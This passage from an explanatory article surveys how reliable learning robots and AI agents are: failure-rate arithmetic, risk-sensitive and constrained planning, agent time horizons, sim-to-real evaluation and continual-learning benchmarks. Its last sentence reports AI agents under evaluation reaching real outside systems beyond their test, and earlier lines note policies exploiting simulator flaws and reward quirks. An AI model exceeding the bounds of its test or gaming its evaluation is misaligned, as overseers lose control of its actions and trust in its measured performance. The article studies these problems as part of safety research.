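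Wear has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot's accumulated risk of failure grows with the cube of its age, as it might when a bearing slowly wears out. Testing 1,000 new robots for 109 days without a failure covers 2.6 million hours, but only of robots less than four months old. Up to 11% of them could fail within their first year, compared with up to 1% if the risk were constant.

A test is also less reliable when all the robots can fail from the same cause. If 1,000 robots run the same software through the same mild summer, the test still covers only one summer's conditions, and all of them may fail in the first heatwave.

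If an agent keeps learning, each update restarts the count of test hours. If 1,000 robots get a new policy every ten days, they run each version for 240,000 hours between them. Even a flawless record over those hours would support only a 90% chance that a robot will run for a year without failing. The makers can argue that successive versions are similar enough to pool their records, but the pooled record would not predict a bad update.

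### A good bet that ruins almost everyone

A high average can also hide near-certain ruin. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on repeated coin tosses. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05$$

so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, which makes the typical factor per round $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, while the typical gambler has half a percent of it left. Only 14% of gamblers are ahead. After 1,000 rounds, about one in 7,000 is, and these few hold enough to keep the average high.

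The physicist Ole Peters argued in 2019 that economists often wrongly average over many parallel gamblers when each person lives through a single sequence of bets. He calls a quantity *ergodic* if its average over many parallel copies equals its average over time for one copy. This differs from the loose use of the word for worlds without traps. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, and Peters recommends maximising its growth rate over time. Under this rule, the gambler stakes only a quarter of their wealth in each round, which changes the factors to 1.125 and 0.9, and wealth typically grows by 0.6% a round.

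Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied in 2020 that economists' standard advice since Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 has been to maximise expected *utility*, not expected wealth. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, this gives the same quarter stake without any assumption about ergodicity. Paul Samuelson had earlier objected to growth-rate rules, arguing that someone with a different attitude to risk can reasonably refuse a strategy that almost certainly wins in the long run.

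The critics are right that expected utility can handle this bet. Peters's warning is still useful in reinforcement learning, where researchers routinely average raw return over many runs. Suppose the kitchen robot earns 2 points an hour working fast, with a 0.1% risk of destruction each hour, or 1 point an hour working carefully, with no risk. Over 1,000 hours, working fast earns an average of 1,265 points and working carefully earns 1,000, although 63% of the fast robots are destroyed by the end. Over a year, the averages are about 2,000 and 8,760. A benchmark that stopped at 1,000 hours would therefore favor working fast, even for a robot meant to run for a year.

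Maximizing a growth rate is also an incomplete objective for robots. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, this rule rejects any action with a chance of total loss, however small. Operating a robot always carries some risk of destroying it, so a robot that followed the rule would do nothing.

### Planning for bad outcomes

A *robust MDP* replaces the single transition function $P$ with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

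$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; V^\pi_P$$

In the garden, a robust robot that can't tell the season always takes the long path, because the short one may be icy. This lowers its success rate in summer by 15 percentage points. The designer also has to choose $\mathcal{U}$. If it leaves out ice, the robot isn't protected from ice. If it includes a flood that blocks both paths, the worst case is equally bad for every choice and can't help the robot decide. Many algorithms simplify the calculation by letting every state and action have its own worst case, but the robot then prepares for an icy lawn, a jammed door and a dying battery all at once.

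*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is less strict. It is the average return over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose a hurried way of clearing the table earns 100 points 98% of the time and −1,000 the rest of the time, while a slow way always earns 70. The hurried way has the higher mean, at 78. But its worst 5% of outcomes consist of 2% at −1,000 and 3% at 100, for an average of

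$$\frac{0.02 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.03 \times 100}{0.05} = -340$$

so an agent that maximises CVaR chooses the slow way. It also learns more slowly, because out of 1,000 episodes only about 50 show how bad the bad outcomes are. And very rare disasters escape it. If the accident happened once in a million attempts, the hurried way would have a CVaR of 99.98, and the agent would ignore the danger just as an ordinary agent would.

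A *constrained MDP* keeps harm separate from reward. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define it by adding one or more cost functions $\mathcal{C}_j$ and limits $d_j$ to the MDP. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

$$V^{\mathcal{C}_j}_\pi(s) \le d_j$$

where the left side is the expected discounted total of cost $j$. A common method multiplies the cost by a price and subtracts it from the reward, raising the price while the agent is over the limit and lowering it when the agent is under. So the agent has to break the limit for a while before the price rises enough to stop it. The limit also applies only on average. With an undiscounted limit of 0.1 broken glasses a day, a robot may break one glass every ten days. It may equally break nothing for 999 days and then pull down a cupboard with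 100 glasses in it.

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an agent should explore only in ways that keep its chance of being able to return to its starting state above a set level, given what it believes about the unknown world. Finding the best policy under this rule is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that are certain to satisfy it. They tested it on a map of Martian terrain, where a rover may be able to roll down a slope it can't climb.

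A rule that allows only actions the agent believes it can undo protects only to the extent that those beliefs are accurate. The rule also excludes useful irreversible actions. For example, a robot that must always be able to restore the kitchen to its earlier state can never crack an egg. Yet some restriction on exploration is hard to avoid. If each ill-judged prompt from a health app has a 1% chance of making the user delete the app, only about 37% of users will still have it after 100 such prompts.

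A *fallback controller* is a simpler, thoroughly tested controller that takes over from the learned policy when a monitor predicts danger. Suppose the learned policy gets into a fatal situation once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor catches 99% of these in time and the fallback always succeeds, the robot's chance of lasting a year rises from 0.016% to 92%. If the fallback succeeds only 90% of the time, the chance is 38%, so the simple controller matters as much as the monitor. The usual fallback is to stop, which is a bad choice for a robot halfway down the stairs or holding a pan of hot oil. False alarms also reduce how much work the robot does, since it stops each time.

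### Adapting without breaking the rules

These methods mostly assume the world stays the same. Coursey and colleagues tested what happens when it changes, using three simulated tasks with five runs each. In the first, a cheetah had to run without exceeding 3.2 metres a second, and every million steps it lost a leg or got one back. In the second, an ant went through similar injuries. In the third, a robot arm turned off a tap, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated all three, with a mug of coffee in the way. The cost was the mug's tilt, from 0 to 90 degrees.

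The table compares five of the eight algorithms. CPO and CPPO-PID are methods for constrained MDPs. EWC penalizes changes to important weights to prevent forgetting. *Safe EWC*, one of two new methods in the paper, combines EWC with a reward of $r - 5\mathcal{C}$.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
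| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

On the cheetah, Safe EWC forgot less than the other four methods and broke the speed limit least. The arm was much harder. When its task changed from the tap to the button, CPO tipped the mug far more often, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The same spike occurred when the button task came up a second time. Safe EWC had no such spike, but it succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

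Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to respect constraints and avoid forgetting at the same time. The arm results are less clear support for this, because an arm that seldom reaches the button is also unlikely to hit the mug on the way. Safe EWC's formula deducts 450 points for each step with a fallen mug, which strongly discourages the arm from approaching that part of the table. The costs also varied so much that the ranking by cost is uncertain (PPO's standard deviation was 245,724, more than twice its mean). The conflict hardly appeared in the ant results, where Safe EWC earned about as much reward as the constrained methods at less than half their cost, though it forgot somewhat more than two of them did.

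Their other new method, CF-EWC, protects a weight less if it contributed to costly behaviour. This makes the behaviour easier to unlearn but doesn't ensure that the agent learns a better one, and the method didn't reliably reduce violations.

They also tried moving the safety penalty from the reward to the network's training loss. Violations rose, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak in the loss. But the published results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

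Agents in the study were told when each change occurred, and every violation was treated as something to reduce, not as a final failure. Real robots will often have neither advantage.

### How long systems have run

There is little evidence on how learning robots perform over long periods. A robot that made espresso for 13 hours without a break is among the better examples, but even if it made no mistakes, the rule of three would only give an upper bound on its failure rate of about one every four hours. Frozen policies have been tested for longer. The controller for stratospheric balloons was tested in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, although a balloon that drifts off station can often drift back, so most of its errors were recoverable.

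Language-model agents can run for long periods in simulation at little risk. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant behaviour from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's context filled up, so a larger memory alone might not prevent them. The models tested are now old, and current ones may fail much less often.

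Rabanser and colleagues tested more recent models, though on short tasks. They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Calibration and compliance with safety rules improved noticeably. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

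In newer tests by OpenAI itself, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt must then be between 62.5%, if it gets each question either always or never right, and about 91%, if all the questions are equally hard for it ($0.91^5 \approx 0.625$). At the same average accuracy, a user would much prefer a model that always fails on the same questions, because the user can learn which ones to avoid.

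### From 50% to 80% and beyond

The best-known measurements of language-model agents come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long human experts take to complete them, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

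Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. This is the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing a horizon of only about 4 hours at 80% success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliability at all. METR responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

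Similar growth still leaves a large gap. If the two horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, METR's type of curve becomes

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + t/16}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in hours. The predicted horizon is then 51 minutes for 95% success and about 10 minutes for 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. There is also reason to doubt the curve in just this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If so, the real 99% horizon could be far from 10 minutes in either direction.

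A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can operate. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish tasks that take a person 16 hours much faster, and METR counts a thousand one-hour tasks in a row as one-hour tasks. Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an independent 80% chance at each of ten tasks completes them all 11% of the time. If an agent instead always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks, and someone knows which ones, it can complete ten tasks chosen from them without a failure.

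Models perform worse at work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference arises because METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and an insider may need only a tenth as long. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

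METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

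Mistakes have severe consequences in few of METR's original tasks, as METR acknowledges in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A programmer who introduces a bug can usually find it and try again. A kitchen robot can likewise restack a badly stacked plate, but it can't repair one it has dropped and broken.

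## Benchmarks built to resemble real conditions

A benchmark score measures performance under the benchmark's own conditions. If mistakes there have little consequence, observations are clean and nothing ever changes, a high score is weak evidence of how a robot will do in a kitchen. Some researchers have therefore added the missing difficulties to their benchmarks. Others have checked whether robots that do well in a simulator also do well outside it.

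### Nine challenges and a test suite

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list nine problems that hold reinforcement learning back from real use (this is Nir Levine, not Sergey):

1. learning on the live system from few samples
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. states and actions with many dimensions
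4. constraints that the system should never or rarely violate
5. partial observability and change
6. several objectives at once, or a poorly specified reward
7. choosing actions fast enough
8. learning offline from logs
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system

The list comes from the researchers' experience with applied projects. Their test suite covers all but the last item by adding adjustable disturbances to simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged walker walk. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) points out that suites like this one simulate some real difficulties in virtual tasks but don't address real problems directly. The tasks also keep several of the usual conveniences, such as episodes that restart and a reward computed by the program.

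### What the disturbances cost

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes per task, with five runs each. Scores fell quickly as delays in observations or actions grew. Delayed rewards did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid, the hardest task.

Delayed actions are difficult because the latest observation does not contain everything the agent needs. If each action takes effect three steps late, the agent also has to know which three actions are still pending. It can handle this by including its recent actions in its input, as Hester and Stone did in 2013 for a vehicle with slow brakes.

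Brief sensor faults did less harm when the sensor stuck at its last value than when it dropped out, probably because the last value was still nearly right. Extra inputs of pure noise hardly mattered. In another experiment, many D4PG policies trained without disturbances failed completely when the simulated body was changed, for example by lengthening the pole or altering the friction.

The researchers then combined the disturbances. In the easy version, observations and actions each arrive three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors have a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out, and the noise and changes to the body are slight. The table shows D4PG's average scores out of 1,000.

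| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm had come close to its best score under each easy disturbance alone, but the easy version combines nine of them. On the walker, small losses from each could explain the drop in the table. If each disturbance lowered the score by 7%, the agent would keep $0.93^9 \approx 52\%$ of it, as it did. On the humanoid, each would have to lower the score by about 22%, so there the disturbances probably worsened one another's effects.

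These agents trained with the disturbances switched on, so the table measures how well they could learn under such conditions.

### How later methods fare

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) tested an agent on camera-based versions of the suite's walker and four-legged robot tasks. The agent first explored the undisturbed world without rewards and learned a model of it, then adapted to the disturbed world over 100,000 frames. On the easy and medium versions of the four-legged task, it did better than an agent trained from scratch on the disturbed task for a million frames. The comparison doesn't count the exploration phase, which took up to two million frames, but all of those frames came from the undisturbed world.

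Methods designed for delays can help a lot on some tasks and very little on others. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trains agents to estimate the current state from old observations. As the delay grew from 4 to 16 steps, one variant's score fell from 111 to 98 on one dataset and from 49 to 3 on another.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison. Their library contains 17 algorithms designed for robustness and six standard ones, and they tested policies under 273 disturbance settings. They trained each policy by its own method, then froze it before introducing the disturbances. The robust algorithms did better on average, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task. When several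 disturbances occurred together, even the strongest methods fell below half their normal score. These results can't be compared directly with the 2020 numbers because the tasks and disturbances differ, but combined disturbances are evidently still a problem.

A method's stated purpose was also a poor predictor of where it performed best. For instance, the algorithm that performed best when actions were disturbed had been designed for disturbed observations.

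Policies with the same task score can differ in important ways. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods both reached 99.6% performance, but one kept within its limit on joint movement in 84% of episodes and the other in none. Robustness can also depend on the type of disturbance. A vision-language-action model that had learned to insert a battery into a computer mouse kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% when the camera image was blurred.

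### From simulator to robot

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between performance in a simulator and on a real machine. Behdin and colleagues trace it to several causes. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear. Rendered images differ from camera images, and the timing of real sensors and motors differs from that in the simulator. The real world also contains disturbances that are missing from the simulator.

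*Domain randomisation* is a common response. The simulator draws new physical parameters $\xi$, such as friction or mass, for each training episode, and the agent maximises its average return over all of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ V^\pi_{P_\xi} \right]$$

A robust MDP would optimize for the worst $\xi$ instead of the average one. The designer has to choose the distribution $p(\xi)$. If the simulated drawers need a pull of 2 to 6 newtons, the robot may learn to pull every drawer with a little over 6, and a real drawer that has swollen and needs 8 will stay shut. If the designer extends the range to 20 newtons, the robot may pull so hard that it spills the cutlery from a light drawer. A policy with memory can do better because it can adjust the pull based on how the drawer responds.

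In Chen and colleagues' tests, a version of SAC trained with domain randomisation handled changed physics best, so the method works for the kind of change it covers. Behdin and colleagues object that it assumes designers can close the gap between simulation and reality before deployment. They acknowledge large savings, such as a grasping system that needed 5,000 real attempts instead of 580,000, but argue that the agent stops learning once it enters the real world. This objection is stronger for a drawer that keeps swelling than for one whose stiffness is fixed but unknown.

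### How well simulated scores predict real ones

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cites early studies in which good performance in simulation did not automatically carry over to the real world. Even a realistic-looking simulator therefore needs to be checked against real trials.

*SimFoundry* (2026) describes two common measures of agreement. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how badly the simulator misorders policies:

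$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |x_i - x_j| \; v_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 40% of the time in reality, and 70%, 75% and 30% in simulation. The correlation is 0.96, although the simulator picks the wrong winner. The rank violation is $(10 + 10 + 0)/3 \approx 6.7$ points, which is small because the two misordered policies are nearly as good as each other.

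Recent simulators do fairly well at comparing policies. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated scores for picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks. The evidence for opening and closing things was positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned world model instead of a hand-built simulator, and its ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard of real results.

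The scores themselves are less trustworthy. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly above the real ones. Chance can explain part of such a gap. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used only 16 to 27 trials for each version of a policy. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

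Another approach uses a few real trials to correct the simulator's estimate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated trials, and in 70% of 50 real trials, each paired with a simulated trial from the same starting position. If the simulator is wrong in only a tenth of the pairs, always by predicting success, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 6.5 for the real trials alone. But if the simulated and real outcomes within each pair are unrelated, the corrected estimate's standard error is nearly 9 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tries to make the pairs agree better by averaging 20 simulated trials whose starting positions lie within a 2-centimetre square.

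These studies support using simulators to choose between policies for short tasks, but not to certify that a robot breaks at most one glass in 10,000 grips. An error of a few percentage points is hundreds of times larger than that failure rate. Simulated and real results may also agree less for policies trained for a long time in the same simulator, because those policies can learn to exploit its flaws.

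### Test beds for continual learning

None of these comparisons tests whether an agent should keep learning. Most benchmarks for that purpose switch the agent from one task to another. Continual World gives a simulated robot arm a sequence of manipulation tasks, and Coursey and colleagues adapted it for their tests with the coffee mug. Abbas and colleagues cycled agents through Atari games. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) uses recorded data from a series of video-game scenarios to test forgetting, adaptation and the use of memory.

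JellyBean World has no episodes. Its agent moves through an endless grid and collects items. According to Bowling and Elelimy, few researchers have adopted it. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgarCL, a more complex world without episodes, based on the online game Agar.io. The agent is a round cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells. A cell's speed is $100/m^{0.439}$, where $m$ is its mass, so a cell of mass 1,000 moves only a fifth as fast as a new one of mass 25. The agent's view also widens as it grows. If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent starts again small, but the world doesn't reset and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained.

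| Test bed | What changes | Could one fixed policy be optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Continual World | The arm's task | Yes, if the agent can tell which task is running |
| Switching Atari games | The game | Yes, because the screen shows which game it is |
| Navigation scenarios | The scenario | Yes, if the agent can tell them apart |
| Damaged cheetah and ant | Which legs work | Yes, if the agent can sense the damage |
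| JellyBean World | The agent's surroundings | Yes, unless the experimenter also changes the rewards |
| AgarCL | Speed, view and rivals | Probably, with enough memory and capacity |

Most of these test beds are meant to test whether an agent forgets or loses plasticity while it learns. They can do this even if a fixed policy can be optimal, but in that case they can't show that the environment requires continual learning.

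AgarCL is the hardest case. Mohamed and colleagues froze copies of their best agent, trained with PPO, after 32 million and 48 million steps. In the harder settings, the copies' performance collapsed as they kept playing. But the other cells follow fixed, hand-written rules, and the agent's speed depends on its mass in a fixed way, so a better fixed policy might have coped. Three standard algorithms and three methods for preserving plasticity also did poorly in the full game, so these agents lack more than the ability to keep learning.

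To demonstrate a need for continual learning in an experiment, an agent that keeps learning would have to outperform the best frozen policy it could represent, including one with memory that was trained on all the variations.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, ask for more than never-ending learning and list ten desirable properties. The first concerns how the agent is tested. It should learn throughout, without being told when the task changes and without the world being reset. A benchmark can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. EARL, for example, removes most of the resets, and ARC-AGI-3 removes the instructions. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten properties, and they propose a small persistent world for testing many of them together.

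Repeated use of one format also encourages methods that depend on its quirks. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) describes a standard test in which a network learns image categories in groups and old categories never return. A network can exploit this by avoiding old categories while learning new ones. Another such quirk is the rule that ends an episode when the hopper falls, which biased recorded data enough for agents with wrong rewards to stay upright.

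### Four foundations under criticism

Bowling and Elelimy argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of benchmark. They name four foundations of reinforcement learning research that they consider unsuited to continual learning and propose a replacement for each.

| Usual foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| The MDP, with its usual assumptions about the environment | The history process |
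| Learning should produce a finished policy or value function | Learning should produce good behaviour in response to experience |
| The measure of success is the expected sum of rewards | The measure is regret about the situations the agent actually met |
| Benchmarks have episodes | Benchmarks have no resets and no obvious complete state |

They think the foundations support one another. A researcher who wants a finished policy needs an environment in which an optimal policy exists, which suggests an MDP. Estimating a policy's expected return then requires many comparable attempts, which episodes provide, and a benchmark with episodes makes a finished policy look like the natural goal. Even tasks that could go on forever, such as the cheetah's run, usually have a time limit.

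This is a fair description of common practice, although an MDP doesn't require episodes. The fourth replacement is still mostly aspirational, because Bowling and Elelimy don't propose a benchmark of their own.

### Deviation regret

Their replacement for expected return compares the agent's behaviour with a *deviation* $\phi$, a systematic change to its policies. A deviation replaces each policy the agent selects with another, for example "always take the short path". The deviation regret is

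$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_t\right] \right)$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's actual history up to time $t$, $\sigma$ is its learning rule, $\phi(\sigma)$ is the same rule with the deviation applied, and $H$ is how far ahead the evaluation looks. The first expectation is what the agent would have earned from that point with the deviation, and the second is what it could expect without it. An agent passes the test, which they call *hindsight rationality*, if its regret shrinks towards zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

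In the garden, suppose each trip counts by itself ($H = 0$). If a robot always takes the short path, its regret for not always taking the long one is the average difference between their success rates in summer and winter:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.50) = 0.075$$

A robot that switches paths with the seasons has a regret of −0.075 for the same deviation, so it would have done worse by always taking the long path.

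On any given trip, the robot never sees what would have happened on the other path, but it can estimate this by sometimes taking that path at random. If it takes the long path on one trip in ten, it can give each of those trips ten times the weight. Choosing paths at random is harmless in a garden, but near a staircase the robot would sometimes have to take the dangerous path.

Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that deviation regret doesn't rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. The two one-way doors show how wrong such a ranking could be. One robot picks the wrong door and earns nothing forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its regret for that step is about 100 points. No later deviation could earn anything, so it has no further regret, and its average over a million steps is only 0.0001. A second robot picks the right door and earns 0.9 points per step where a fixed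 policy would earn 1. Its average regret is $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, so a ranking by regret would place it below the robot that earns nothing.

The measure can therefore show whether an agent is making good use of its present circumstances, but an irreversible mistake made long ago barely affects it. Bowling and Elelimy accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected return.

### Tuning for a single life

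Somebody has to choose a learning algorithm's settings, such as its step size. Researchers commonly run an agent through its whole simulated lifetime many times with different settings and report the best result. Bagus and colleagues note that many researchers tune the strength of EWC's penalty in hindsight, using data from all the tasks. Meinert and colleagues object that such tuning gives the agent information it could never have if it had only one lifetime. The maker of a kitchen robot would need 20 robot-years to try 20 settings for a year each, and the setting that worked best in that year might not suit the next.

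*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi et al., 2024) proposes choosing an agent's hyperparameters using only data from the first $k$ percent of the experiment. For a robot that works for a year, $k = 1$ allows less than four days of tuning. Under this rule, DQN and SAC generally did poorly in a variety of continuing and changing tasks, but several methods for preserving plasticity did surprisingly well.

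An early period can be misleading because it is often calm. A designer who tunes on a calm period will choose a small step size because it gives the steadiest estimates, and the agent will then adjust slowly when something changes.

Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons. In AgarCL, Mohamed and colleagues tuned some of the standard algorithms but ran the methods for preserving plasticity with standard settings, so those methods might do better than reported.

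### The defence of simple benchmarks

Despite these problems, simple benchmarks let researchers change one difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can do that with the delays in a real kitchen. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues reproduced real difficulties in a simplified form so that they could study each one separately and adjust its severity. That is how they could tell that late observations do far more harm than useless inputs.

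The time needed for real trials is an equally strong argument for simulation. Training their two algorithms on four tasks, with five runs each, took 1.2 million episodes before they added any disturbance. At one minute per episode, a single real robot would need more than two years. In *RoboWorld*, replaying a real-world comparison of eight policies took 100 hours on a graphics processor. Other laboratories can also repeat a simulated experiment exactly, which matters because reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs.

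Bowling and Elelimy list several important achievements built on the foundations they criticise, including DQN, AlphaGo, the Gran Turismo agent, the stratospheric balloons and DeepStack, a poker program that Bowling helped create. These show that the old approach can lead to useful systems, but a list of successes leaves out the methods that did well on benchmarks and never worked anywhere else.

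Simple benchmarks are more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. An algorithm that can't balance a pole when its observations arrive slightly late is unlikely to carry a tray of glasses without dropping them, but success with the pole doesn't guarantee success with the tray.

Simulated tests also let agents fail without harming anyone. But in 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems, so researchers can't assume that a test will stay isolated from them.
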